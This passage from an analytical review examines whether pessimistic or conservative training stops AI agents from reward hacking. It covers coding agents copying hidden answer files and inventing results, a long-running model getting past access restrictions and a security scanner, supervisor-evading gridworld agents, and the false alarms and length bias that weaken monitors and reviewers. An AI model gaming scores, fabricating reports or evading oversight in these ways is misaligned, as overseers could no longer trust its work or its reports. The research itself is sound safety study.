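The results were most striking for glucose control, where penalizing actions left the patient slightly worse off than under the base policy, while penalizing situations closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4. Penalizing situations had only a small advantage in traffic control, and in the pandemic simulator the better method closed only about 11 per cent of the gap.

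These comparisons make both methods look better than they would in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward. But the penalty on situations did well over a wider range of strengths, so designers could be less exact in choosing one. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a language model, but there the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because the task ends after one response. They expect the difference to matter once developers train language models over many turns or with tools.

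Their results support one version of the idea that loopholes are unfamiliar. In the traffic simulator, the agent raised the average speed by blocking highway on-ramps with its cars. Human drivers sometimes stop on an on-ramp, but they rarely stay there indefinitely. An agent that tracked the results of its actions could notice something unusual that a check on only its next move would miss.

But the description still matters, because hiding a fault would look routine unless the coding agent's state recorded whether anyone had changed the program since the tests last failed.

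### Exploits made of ordinary programming

Coding agents provide the best evidence that these loopholes occur outside simple simulations. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which agents got high scores by interfering with the scoring code or finding answers the scorer used. The exploits consisted of operations that programmers use constantly, such as reading stored values, defining functions and replacing one piece of code with another, and they counted as cheating because of what the agents used those operations for.

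METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs by an early version of o3, an OpenAI model, on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one task. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have suggested exploits or made them easier to find. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, so the cause is uncertain.

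METR knew of only one human who had cheated on the tasks in the way the models did, even though people were paid more for higher scores. This is encouraging for methods that keep an agent close to human behaviour, since it suggests that people seldom use these exploits even though they often use the operations involved. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

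Thaman (2026) designed the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* to measure how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The agents processed data, searched logs and improved program performance, using the usual tools for running commands and handling files. In one run, o3 listed the contents of a folder, found an answer file that the task had not mentioned and copied the answers. This took two operations, while the honest solution would have taken about eight. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote a report with invented results instead of training and testing a model.

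Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven linked tasks, so a model that never cheated in 75 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 4 per cent. Thaman also found that the models wrote out an explicit rationale in their reasoning for 72 per cent of the exploits, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, described its invented report as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

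More recent models still cheat in similar ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. Cursor used another model to review the runs, and it classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known answer. Programmers often look up existing solutions, which is usually acceptable, but doing so defeats the purpose of a test meant to measure whether the model can solve the problem itself. The 63 per cent is uncertain because it relies on a model's classification, but looking up an answer would have been a familiar step for the agent.

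Making the environment harder to exploit can help a lot. Thaman cut the exploit rate this way by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent, without making the agents less successful at their tasks. Removing the agent's access to the answer file led it to solve the task honestly. However, Rogero reports that agents often escalate when people close off one way of cheating, and that in 2026 some went as far as coordinated cyberattacks. If the remaining exploits require stranger steps, conservatism has a better chance of catching them, so it might work best after designers have removed the easy shortcuts.

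Training can also make exploits familiar. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model exploited its instructions more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings but only 43 per cent elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest this may be because many of the training tasks involved coding. The models may have learned similar exploits on those tasks, or may have generalized from honest reasoning.

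Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined what else a model learns when it gets away with cheating in realistic training environments. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A pessimistic agent that had often seen exploits rewarded would have little reason to be uncertain about them.

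### A long-running model at work

These results come from tests and training environments, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from use inside the company. OpenAI had built a model to work on difficult problems for very long periods, and researchers gave it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model spent about an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access, then followed the contest's instructions and published its work.

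Programmers routinely submit code to GitHub, and the contest's instructions asked for it. The submission was wrong because OpenAI had told the model to post elsewhere and had tried to block outside access. But other steps were less ordinary. Earlier models had given up on submitting their work when they met the restrictions, and OpenAI described the new model's failures as novel. A strong aversion to unfamiliar actions might have stopped the model while it was looking for a way around the restrictions, even if the final submission would not have seemed unusual.

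In another case, a model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and tried again after a security scanner blocked its first attempt. OpenAI used this case to argue that every step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The company had paused access to the long-running model because of incidents like these, and before restoring access it added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.

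OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were of low severity. OpenAI also reported no serious evasions in the several weeks after it restored access. These results are encouraging, but the company gave no rates for missed evasions or false alarms, and it later had to adjust the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The monitor's success would not show that evasions are unfamiliar, because it detects violations, not novelty.

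### When the whole sequence is new

A defender of conservatism can reply that an agent should judge whole sequences, because a combination of familiar steps may be unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows for this by letting an event depend on the agent's whole history. But a practical agent can't treat every new sequence as a warning, because nearly every long sequence is new.

If an agent has 50 possible actions and takes 20 steps, there are 50^20, or about 10^34, possible sequences. A company that recorded a billion sequences a day for a century would have seen fewer than one in 10^20 of them. Real work is more repetitive than this, but even if only three actions made sense at each step, there would be about 3.5 billion sequences. A team that completed a thousand a day would see at most about 0.1 per cent of them in ten years, so an agent that asked about every new sequence would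 ask almost every time.

The low probability of a sequence is also weak evidence of a loophole, because any long piece of work is improbable when measured this way. If an honest agent takes 20 steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, the probability of that exact sequence is about one in a million.

Designers could look for short patterns instead. With 50 actions there are only 2,500 possible pairs and 125,000 possible triples, so an agent could learn which ones are normal. A pattern such as "tests fail, build script runs, tests pass" might then stand out. But if the agent did an hour of unrelated work between the failure and the build, no three consecutive actions would contain the whole pattern. Looking for longer patterns would bring back the enormous number of possibilities. Ignoring unrelated work requires someone to decide, or a system to learn, which earlier events matter.

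Even a good detector may produce too many false alarms. Suppose agents carry out a million ordinary sequences and ten evasions, and the detector flags 1 per cent of the ordinary sequences and nine of the evasions. It raises 10,009 alarms, of which about one in 1,100 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 834 hours. Reviewers may also dismiss a real evasion after seeing so many false alarms.

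Catching all ten evasions would barely help, since about one alarm in 1,000 would then be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only nine of the million ordinary sequences, instead of 10,000. The problem is much smaller when evasions are common, as the next table shows for a million total sequences and the same error rates.

| Real evasions | Evasions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
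|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 7,000 | 6,300 | 9,930 | 39% |
| 139,000 | 125,100 | 8,610 | 94% |

The lower two rows use o3's rate on HCAST and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate on Thaman's benchmark. Sequence-level detection might therefore be useful for agents that cheat as often as these did, but it becomes less useful as developers make cheating rarer. The rare evasions that remain could still be the most serious. All three rows assume that the detector catches 90 per cent of evasions, which requires evasions to look different from ordinary work. If they looked the same, the detector would flag only 1 per cent of them.

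METR ran into these difficulties when it looked for reward hacking. On RE-Bench, its researchers started with runs that had unusually high scores, so they were looking for unfamiliar results rather than unfamiliar actions. This could not work on HCAST, where scores were capped at 1 and a successful cheat looked like any other success, so they had another model read the transcripts. Both methods had a "very high false-positive rate", and the researchers used them only to choose runs for people to examine. On one set of runs, both methods found the same two cases, the model found two others, and the search for high scores found one other.

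Thaman had fewer false alarms with a program that applied fixed rules to a record of everything the agents did. He checked 50 runs it had flagged and disagreed with only three, and he found no missed exploits in 50 runs it had not flagged. In the three false alarms, an agent had harmlessly listed the files in a folder without using what it found. Other runs had exploits that started with the same step. But the rules worked well partly because Thaman had designed the tasks and knew which files the agents were not supposed to read.

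### The same premise in computer security

Computer security researchers have debated a similar premise for decades. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) rests on the hypothesis that exploiting a computer system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of the system. If so, a program that learns what normal use looks like could detect attacks that nobody has described in advance. For example, someone trying to break in might enter an unusual number of wrong passwords, and an employee leaking documents might log in at odd hours or send them to a printer she doesn't normally use.

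This approach has the same attraction and weakness as pessimism. For example, an employee who prints confidential documents every day could leak them through her usual printer during working hours without changing how she uses the computer.

Carrie Gates and Carol Taylor challenged the premise in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006). They argued that researchers had carried over Denning's assumptions from single computers to whole networks with little examination. They questioned, among others, the assumptions that attacks are rare, that attacks differ from normal activity and that abnormal activity is malicious. Either of the last two can be wrong on its own. An attack that resembles normal traffic goes unnoticed, while a harmless change, such as new software, can set off alarms.

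In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning was so rarely used in practice to detect abnormal network activity, despite extensive research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing activity similar to what it has seen than at finding meaningful exceptions. Normal traffic is also highly varied, mistakes can have serious consequences, and operators can't tell from an alarm about unusual activity whether it is an attack. They advised researchers to focus on well-defined threats instead of looking for anything abnormal.

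The parallel isn't exact, because designers can see an AI agent's actions in more detail than a network operator can see an intruder's, and they can sometimes read its reasoning. A pessimistic agent also judges its own uncertainty about reward, which might be more informative than how unusual its commands are. Still, security researchers had strong reasons to make novelty detection work, and their experience is evidence that unfamiliarity is hard to use as a sign of danger, even when some attacks are unfamiliar.

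### Removing the incentive to combine steps

Another approach removes an agent's reason to combine steps into an exploit, so that nobody has to recognize the combination. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. The coding agent's loophole meets this definition if the build script and the tests are separate steps. The tests would fail without the script, and the script earns nothing unless the agent then runs the tests.

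An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses actions to increase the sum of its present and future rewards. An agent trained with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) learns only from the reward for its current step. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the step seems likely to be later. The overseer must score the step without waiting to see how it turns out.

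Suppose the programmer gives an approval score of 0.5 to a serious attempt at repair and 0.3 to running the script after a failure. The expected later reward is 0.6 for repair and 0.9 for the script. An ordinary learner adds approval and later reward, gets 1.1 for repair and 1.2 for the script, and runs the script. A MONA agent compares only the approval scores, so it tries to repair the program. The later passing tests do not affect its choice, no matter how often it has seen the script produce them.

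Farquhar and colleagues prove a corresponding result about incentives. When an ordinary learner chooses an action, it has an incentive to control all its later situations and rewards. A MONA agent does not, though it may still have an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A clever agent might therefore mislead the overseer about an action's likely effects, but it would gain nothing at that moment from setting up an exploit for later.

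They tested this in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but overly simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Each method had ten training runs, and both received the same feedback.

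In the next environment, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary learner found a way to convey nationality through the summary without alerting a monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary learner's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

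The remaining environment was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. By obstructing the camera's view, the agent could push in two blocks and be rewarded for both. It earned 1 for each block and lost 0.01 for each step. If the intended solution took 10 steps and the exploit took 25, the totals would be 0.90 and 1.75, so an agent that planned far enough ahead would prefer the exploit. Agents became more likely to obstruct the camera as the researchers let them plan further ahead. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

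These results are good evidence that removing the incentive can prevent multi-step exploits even if nobody can detect them. But the environments were simple and designed to contain a particular exploit, and the two with language models had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the choice of approval score is critical. When they scored a loan summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, the agent again learned to convey nationality.

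An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies its overseer can appreciate, so it will miss some excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous AlphaGo move that top Go players first took for a blunder. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve monitoring first. The case for MONA may be stronger now that some agents work for hours or days on their own.

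MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, and designers decide what counts as a step. If one command both ran the build script and tested the program, the coding agent could regenerate the tests and collect its reward in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The overseer must also know what to disapprove of. A programmer who thinks of the script as a harmless part of the morning routine might score it 0.6, and the MONA agent would then run it instead of repairing the program.

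## Specification gaming with ordinary behaviour

Some exploits use only ordinary steps in ordinary combinations. A system that answers questions can raise its score by making its answers longer, more cautious or more neatly laid out, as people do every day. Developers usually score a language model's answers with a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which ones they would prefer. The language model games this specification if it learns to write answers that score higher but are no better or even worse.

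Whether pessimism can prevent this depends on why the reward model overrates an answer.

### Missing data and a wrong target

A reward model may overrate an answer because it has seen too few answers like it. The score is then partly a guess, and models trained on slightly different data would score the answer differently, so a pessimistic agent marks it down. But a reward model may also reliably measure the wrong thing. If the people who compared the answers tended to favour long ones, every model trained on their choices will probably overrate long answers. Collecting more choices from the same people will make the models' scores more consistent without correcting this bias.

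Take three reward models that each give an answer its true quality plus 0.01 for every word.

| Answer | True quality | Bonus for length | Score from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 500 words | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The three models agree exactly, so the standard deviation of their scores is zero, and an agent can subtract any multiple of it without changing the scores. Taking the lowest of the three scores also gives the long answer a 9. The worse answer therefore wins, even though an answer of 500 words is quite ordinary.

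It would have helped if the three models had given different bonuses for length. If they added 0.002, 0.01 and 0.018 points per word, the average scores would still be 7 for the short answer and 9 for the long one, but the lowest scores would be 5.4 and 5. An agent that judged answers by their lowest score would choose the short answer, which is the better one, even though all three models still reward length.

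Each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. The spread between models reflects only the second part. If the shared part is typically 3 points and each model's own part is typically 1, the average of three models is off by about 3.06 points. The average of a hundred models is still off by 3.00, but the agent sees models that differ by only about a point.

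Researchers often build such a group of models, called an ensemble, by training each member on a different random sample of the same comparisons. This shows how much the scores depend on which comparisons were included, but the samples all reflect the tastes of the same people. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that reward-model ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

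These errors are related to Goodhart's law, the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish several variants. In regressional Goodhart, the measure reflects other factors as well as the goal, so picking the highest score also selects for those factors. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal within a certain range, but the highest scores lie far outside it, where the relationship no longer holds.

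Conservatism is best suited to preventing extremal Goodhart, because extreme cases are usually unfamiliar. Regressional Goodhart, where selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises it, can happen among ordinary options. Pessimism still helps if that other factor is noise from a lack of data. A high average from three ratings is more likely to be luck than one from three hundred, so it makes sense to discount it. But if raters consistently prefer longer answers, no amount of data will lead the agent to discount the score.

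### Exploits that leave familiar ground

There is a good general reason to expect a powerful search for high scores to find unfamiliar answers: people have compared only a tiny part of what a language model could write, and a reward model is likely to make larger errors on the rest. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points on ordinary answers and 2 points on strange ones. The most overrated of a thousand ordinary answers will score about 0.65 points too high, while the most overrated of a million strange ones will score about 9.7 points too high. A search over both kinds will probably return a strange answer.

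Designers can correct many of these errors by collecting feedback on the strange answers and retraining the reward model. That may be too late if an agent can work out a harmful plan internally and succeed on its first attempt. A detector of unfamiliar outcomes has an easier task than the reward model because it only has to recognize that an outcome is strange, not estimate how good it is.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, found evidence that reward hacking does lead to unfamiliar answers. They gave a reward model an information bottleneck, which limits what its internal description of an answer can contain. If X is the pair of answers, S the internal description and Y the human preference, training aims to maximize

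I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The best description predicts people's preferences and retains little else about the answers. When a language model over-optimized its reward, many of its answers appeared as outliers in this internal space. The same did not happen in a reward model without the bottleneck.

They also ran a simulation in which a larger reward model stood in for the human judges, so that they could measure the "true" score. In one version they deliberately mislabelled 25 per cent of the comparisons. With a standard reward model, the true score fell late in training while the measured score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising. This result is useful, but more data would average out random mislabelling. If a hundred judges each had a 25 per cent chance of mislabelling a comparison, the majority would almost certainly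 be right, whereas a preference for length that they all shared would still affect the majority's choice.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the finding to four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. They compared each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 label an answer as hacked if it was excessively cautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive. The hacked answers were consistently outliers, while the normal ones stayed close to the answers from before training.

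They measured how far an answer had moved by its Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where s is the answer's internal description, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier answers' descriptions. With a single feature, this is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the earlier answers had a standard deviation of 2 in one feature and 0.1 in an unrelated one, a shift of 1 would count as 0.5 in the first case and 10 in the second. A change is therefore unfamiliar if the answers used to vary little in that respect.

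Developers can use the same distance to watch for hacking during training. They can calculate each answer's probability under the earlier distribution and track the share of answers below 1 per cent. With a standard reward model, this share stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. Developers could stop training when they saw the rise.

Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward, and they report a proof that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism in InfoRM's internal space. The table compares the answers of a Llama2-7B model trained this way with those of four alternatives, as judged by GPT-4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

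| Alternative | Wins and losses on helpfulness prompts | Wins and losses on harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8% and 10.9% | 65.8% and 6.4% |
| Standard reward model with a KL penalty | 66.3% and 9.6% | 42.8% and 16.1% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 45.5% and 16.7% | 51.3% and 14.9% |
| InfoRM without the distance penalty | 28.2% and 24.2% | 39.2% and 16.3% |

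The distance penalty made the most difference on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained with InfoRM alone. It also did better than taking the lowest score from an ensemble. This may be because the ensemble's members shared some errors, but the comparison doesn't establish the reason.

However, the hacked answers were reliably unfamiliar only when measured by Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM's internal space. In a standard reward model's internal space, the outliers were more scattered and often were not hacked answers. Even in InfoRM's space, two common alternatives to Mahalanobis distance failed to separate hacked answers clearly from normal ones. Designers would therefore have needed both the right features and the right distance measure.

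The labels are also biased towards blatant exploits. GPT-4 was checking answers for obvious faults, such as repetition, so it might well have labelled a competent 500-word answer normal even if a 200-word answer would have been slightly better. The experiments are strong evidence that blatant reward hacking can be made to look unfamiliar, but they provide little evidence about subtle reward hacking.

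### Choosing the most familiar of many answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies pessimism after training. A common way to improve a language model's results is to have it write N answers to a question and return the one a reward model scores highest. Accuracy typically rises with N at first, then falls as the search finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

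Large searches cause trouble because they are more likely to include rare exploits. Suppose that one in 500 of the model's answers exploits a flaw in the reward model. A search over 8 answers has a 1.6 per cent chance of including such an answer, while a search over 512 has a 64 per cent chance. Because the exploit is rare in this example, avoiding rare answers should help.

Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network should predict well for answers like those it has seen and badly for others, so they use its squared error as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

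adjusted score = reward − λ × squared prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method reverses a technique for encouraging exploration, in which an agent earns extra reward for visiting situations that a network predicts badly.

They tested it on answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The prediction network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To see whether it worked on new types of question, they also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

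| Questions | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

Caution improved accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points when there were 512 answers to choose from (N = 512). Yu and colleagues report a larger gain of 15.5 per cent, but this figure is relative and compares caution at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. They also say that caution's performance rises steadily with N, although their table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

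On the other two sets, more surprisingly, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. On BIG-Bench Hard at N = 512, this was 13 times as accurate as choosing by the reward model's score. The reward model had become so misleading that using it at all lowered accuracy. Familiarity was also acting as a proxy for correctness, and on these sets it was a better proxy than the reward model.

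One of their examples suggests why. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a maths problem first out of 1,000, but caution moved it down to 996th. The answer did not follow the required format, which probably helped make it unfamiliar. On another problem, caution moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. A long answer that followed the format and was wrong in an ordinary way might have escaped the penalty.

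The method's accuracy depends on which features the prediction network is trained to predict. At N = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy was 81.0 per cent with the reward model's features and 74.9 per cent with those of a randomly initialized network. Larger prediction networks reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but were slightly worse at choosing answers, apparently because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar answers.

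Yu and colleagues prove that caution helps in a simplified setting where the true reward is linear. Under fairly strong assumptions, its expected advantage grows at least in proportion to √log N, where N is the number of answers. √log N is only about 1.7 times as large for 512 answers as for 8.

This method would have much more trouble catching a common exploit. The prediction network trains on the language model's own answers, including the bad ones. If one in five of them exploits the reward model, the network will learn to predict such answers well. A search over just 8 answers would have an 83 per cent chance of including at least one, and the method would be unlikely to reject it.

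### What the records leave out

Pessimism sometimes protects an agent even when its reward is wrong, because the data contain few examples of the bad behaviour. In the example of the two answers to the same question, suppose the scores of 7 and 9 are averages of human ratings, and the ratings of any answer have a standard deviation of 2. An average of n ratings then has a standard error of 2/√n. A pessimistic agent subtracts two standard errors from each score. Answers of 200 words have 400 ratings, so their standard error is 0.1 and their score falls from 7 to 6.8.

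| Ratings of 500-word answers | Penalty | Adjusted score | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Short answer |
| 3 | 2.3 | 6.7 | Short answer |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7.0 | Long answer |
| 400 | 0.2 | 8.8 | Long answer |

The raters overvalue length by the same amount in every row. With up to three ratings of long answers, the agent is uncertain enough to choose the better answer. With a fourth, it is no longer uncertain enough and chooses the worse one. Designers who collected more data on long answers, perhaps to be careful, would make the agent behave worse.

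Researchers who train agents on recorded data have called a related tendency a "survival instinct". Suppose someone trains a driving agent on records of ordinary journeys but accidentally sets every reward to zero. An agent that only maximized expected reward would have no reason to prefer the road to the ditch. A pessimistic agent would stay on the road because it assumes the worst about the ditch, which the records don't cover. The drivers' choices would therefore guide it even though the rewards contain no useful information.

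This kind of protection depends on the quality of the records. If half the drivers cut through a hospital's ambulance bay to avoid a red light and nothing bad happens to them in the data, a pessimistic agent will treat the shortcut as well supported, and will take it if its reward depends only on arriving quickly.

The survival instinct helps reconcile the evidence for and against pessimism. Miao and colleagues compared hacked answers with a model's answers from before reinforcement learning, which were presumably rarely as repetitive or overcautious. Yu and colleagues penalized answers unlike a model's typical ones. In both cases, the exploits were rare in the reference data. They are common in the reference data for coding agents that were often rewarded for cheating in training.

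### A conservative start

An agent that continues to learn may also lose its initial protection. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative initial training can even make later reward hacking worse.

They trained a Qwen3-14B language model on people's preferences with Direct Preference Optimisation, which adjusts a model directly from pairs of better and worse answers. A setting called β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. They made three versions, then trained each one further to earn a high average score from three smaller reward models. They measured true performance by the share of GSM8K problems answered correctly. They measured damage by adding up the periods when the reward models' score had grown by more, relative to its starting value, than true performance had.

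| β | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rises with conservatism across the three results, which gives a perfect rank correlation of 1. But three results can be ordered in only six ways, so this order would occur by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report a significance level below 0.05, which three points cannot support. They also give no error bars and do not say how many random seeds they used, although they recommend at least three for future benchmarks.

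The damage figures may not mean much either. The gap between measured and true reward was negative for most of the training, so true reward had usually grown more than measured reward, relative to their starting values. For the least conservative model, the gap fell as low as minus three million. A first batch with no correct answers could produce a gap of that size, because the formula divides by the starting performance plus about one ten-millionth. The damage measure discards negative gaps, but the positive ones depend on the same starting values.

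Their explanation has problems too. They argue that conservative training makes answers less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and into regions where the reward models disagree and the language model can exploit them. But the three versions' answers were almost equally varied, with an entropy of 0.81 to 0.82. The formal argument linking conservatism to variety is also inconsistent, since the proposition states that entropy does not rise with β and the proof concludes that it does not fall. The most conservative model's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative model's, with average distances of about 0.163 and 0.175.

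That last finding would be important if other researchers confirmed it, because it would mean reward models can disagree more about answers that look more familiar. But β also set the strength of the second phase's penalty for departing from the first phase's behaviour, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a conservative start from those of the later penalty.

It also didn't test pessimism about reward, because in the second phase the language model trained on the average of the three scores, with no deduction when they disagreed. The safest conclusion is that conservative initial training doesn't guarantee good behaviour once an agent starts to optimize a flawed score. The claim that more conservatism makes things worse needs much stronger evidence.

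### Gaming a safeguard in the open

Miao, Yu, Sahoo and their colleagues studied language models that answered questions. Their experiments had no safeguards for the models to get around, and an overlong answer to a maths problem is not an evasion. But their results are relevant to any safeguard that relies on a score.

A company might allow an AI agent to change its live software only if a reviewer model gives the agent's written justification a score of at least 8. If the reviewer favours length as the earlier reward models did, a 200-word justification of quality 5 might score 7 and be blocked, while a 500-word justification of quality 4 scores 9 and is approved. The agent can exploit this loophole just by writing a longer document, and adding two more reviewers with the same bias would not close it.

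*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports experiments that come closer to safeguards. Çağatan and Zhao converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text that language models can read. In some puzzles, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want.

In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, the shortest route to the goal crosses a hazardous tile. The agent loses reward for crossing it only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden score penalizes the crossing either way. Over 100 attempts, GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39. The three other models tested also had higher observed rewards than hidden scores, without any training on the task.

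Çağatan and Zhao regard this as specification gaming, but the prompts mentioned no goal or reward, so the models had no stated objective to game. The models also tended to take the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. Any agent that did so would show a gap between the scores, even if it had never noticed the supervisor. The result is better evidence that ordinary behaviour, such as taking the shortest route, can defeat a safeguard.

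Another puzzle, Boat Race, gives an agent reward for crossing arrows on a circular track. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Its observed reward of 9.43 was lower than its hidden score of 12.66, and far below the 24.07 earned by a model that completed laps, even though its behaviour looks like a classic exploit. When the researchers told a different model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. This closed just over half the gap to the model that completed laps without being told to, so misunderstanding was probably a large part of the problem.

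Good scores could be accidental too. In a puzzle that tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a very good hidden score because it mistakenly treated the interruption tile as an item to collect and moved straight onto it.

The evidence for gaming is stronger once models train on the observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning on four smaller Qwen2.5 models, which had performed badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score beforehand. In Boat Race, the two largest of these settled into moving back and forth despite a weak KL penalty, and ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model improved greatly on both measures, reaching about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score, but the researchers had to stop the run before it finished.

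They attribute these failures to a lack of exploration. The models quickly found a rewarding route and kept to it, so they never discovered the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed their settling on that route. Making the models more averse to unfamiliar actions would probably have made matters worse, because the detour around the tile was unfamiliar unless a mentor had shown it to them.

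An agent that knew both routes perfectly might still evade the supervisor. Suppose it gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step, and loses 30 for crossing the tile under supervision. The short route takes 4 steps and the detour takes 10.

| | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor present | 16 | 40 |
| Supervisor absent | 46 | 40 |

An agent with long experience of all four cases is no longer uncertain about them, so pessimism adds no penalty. It will take the detour when the supervisor is watching and cross the tile when she is away. Keeping the agent close to human behaviour would help only if people took the detour even when the supervisor was away.

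## When a capable agent already understands the new action

An agent can predict an action's result without long experience of it. Anyone who reads the build script carefully can work out that it will overwrite the test file, even if nobody has ever run it on a faulty program. If pessimism only makes an agent avoid what it can't predict, it will do little to stop the agent from running the script. The same is true of a loophole as outlandish as dismantling a star, provided the agent understands how to do it.

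### Understanding without trying

Suppose the coding agent starts with two equally credible models of the script. In one, the script always copies the program's output into the test file. In the other, it stops if the program is faulty. The agent has never tried the script on a faulty program, but it can read the documentation and the code of similar scripts. If each piece of this evidence is three times as likely under the copying model, that model has 98.8 per cent of the weight after four pieces and 99.6 per cent after five. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent therefore ignores the other model after the fifth piece. An agent too weak to understand the documentation would still be unsure.

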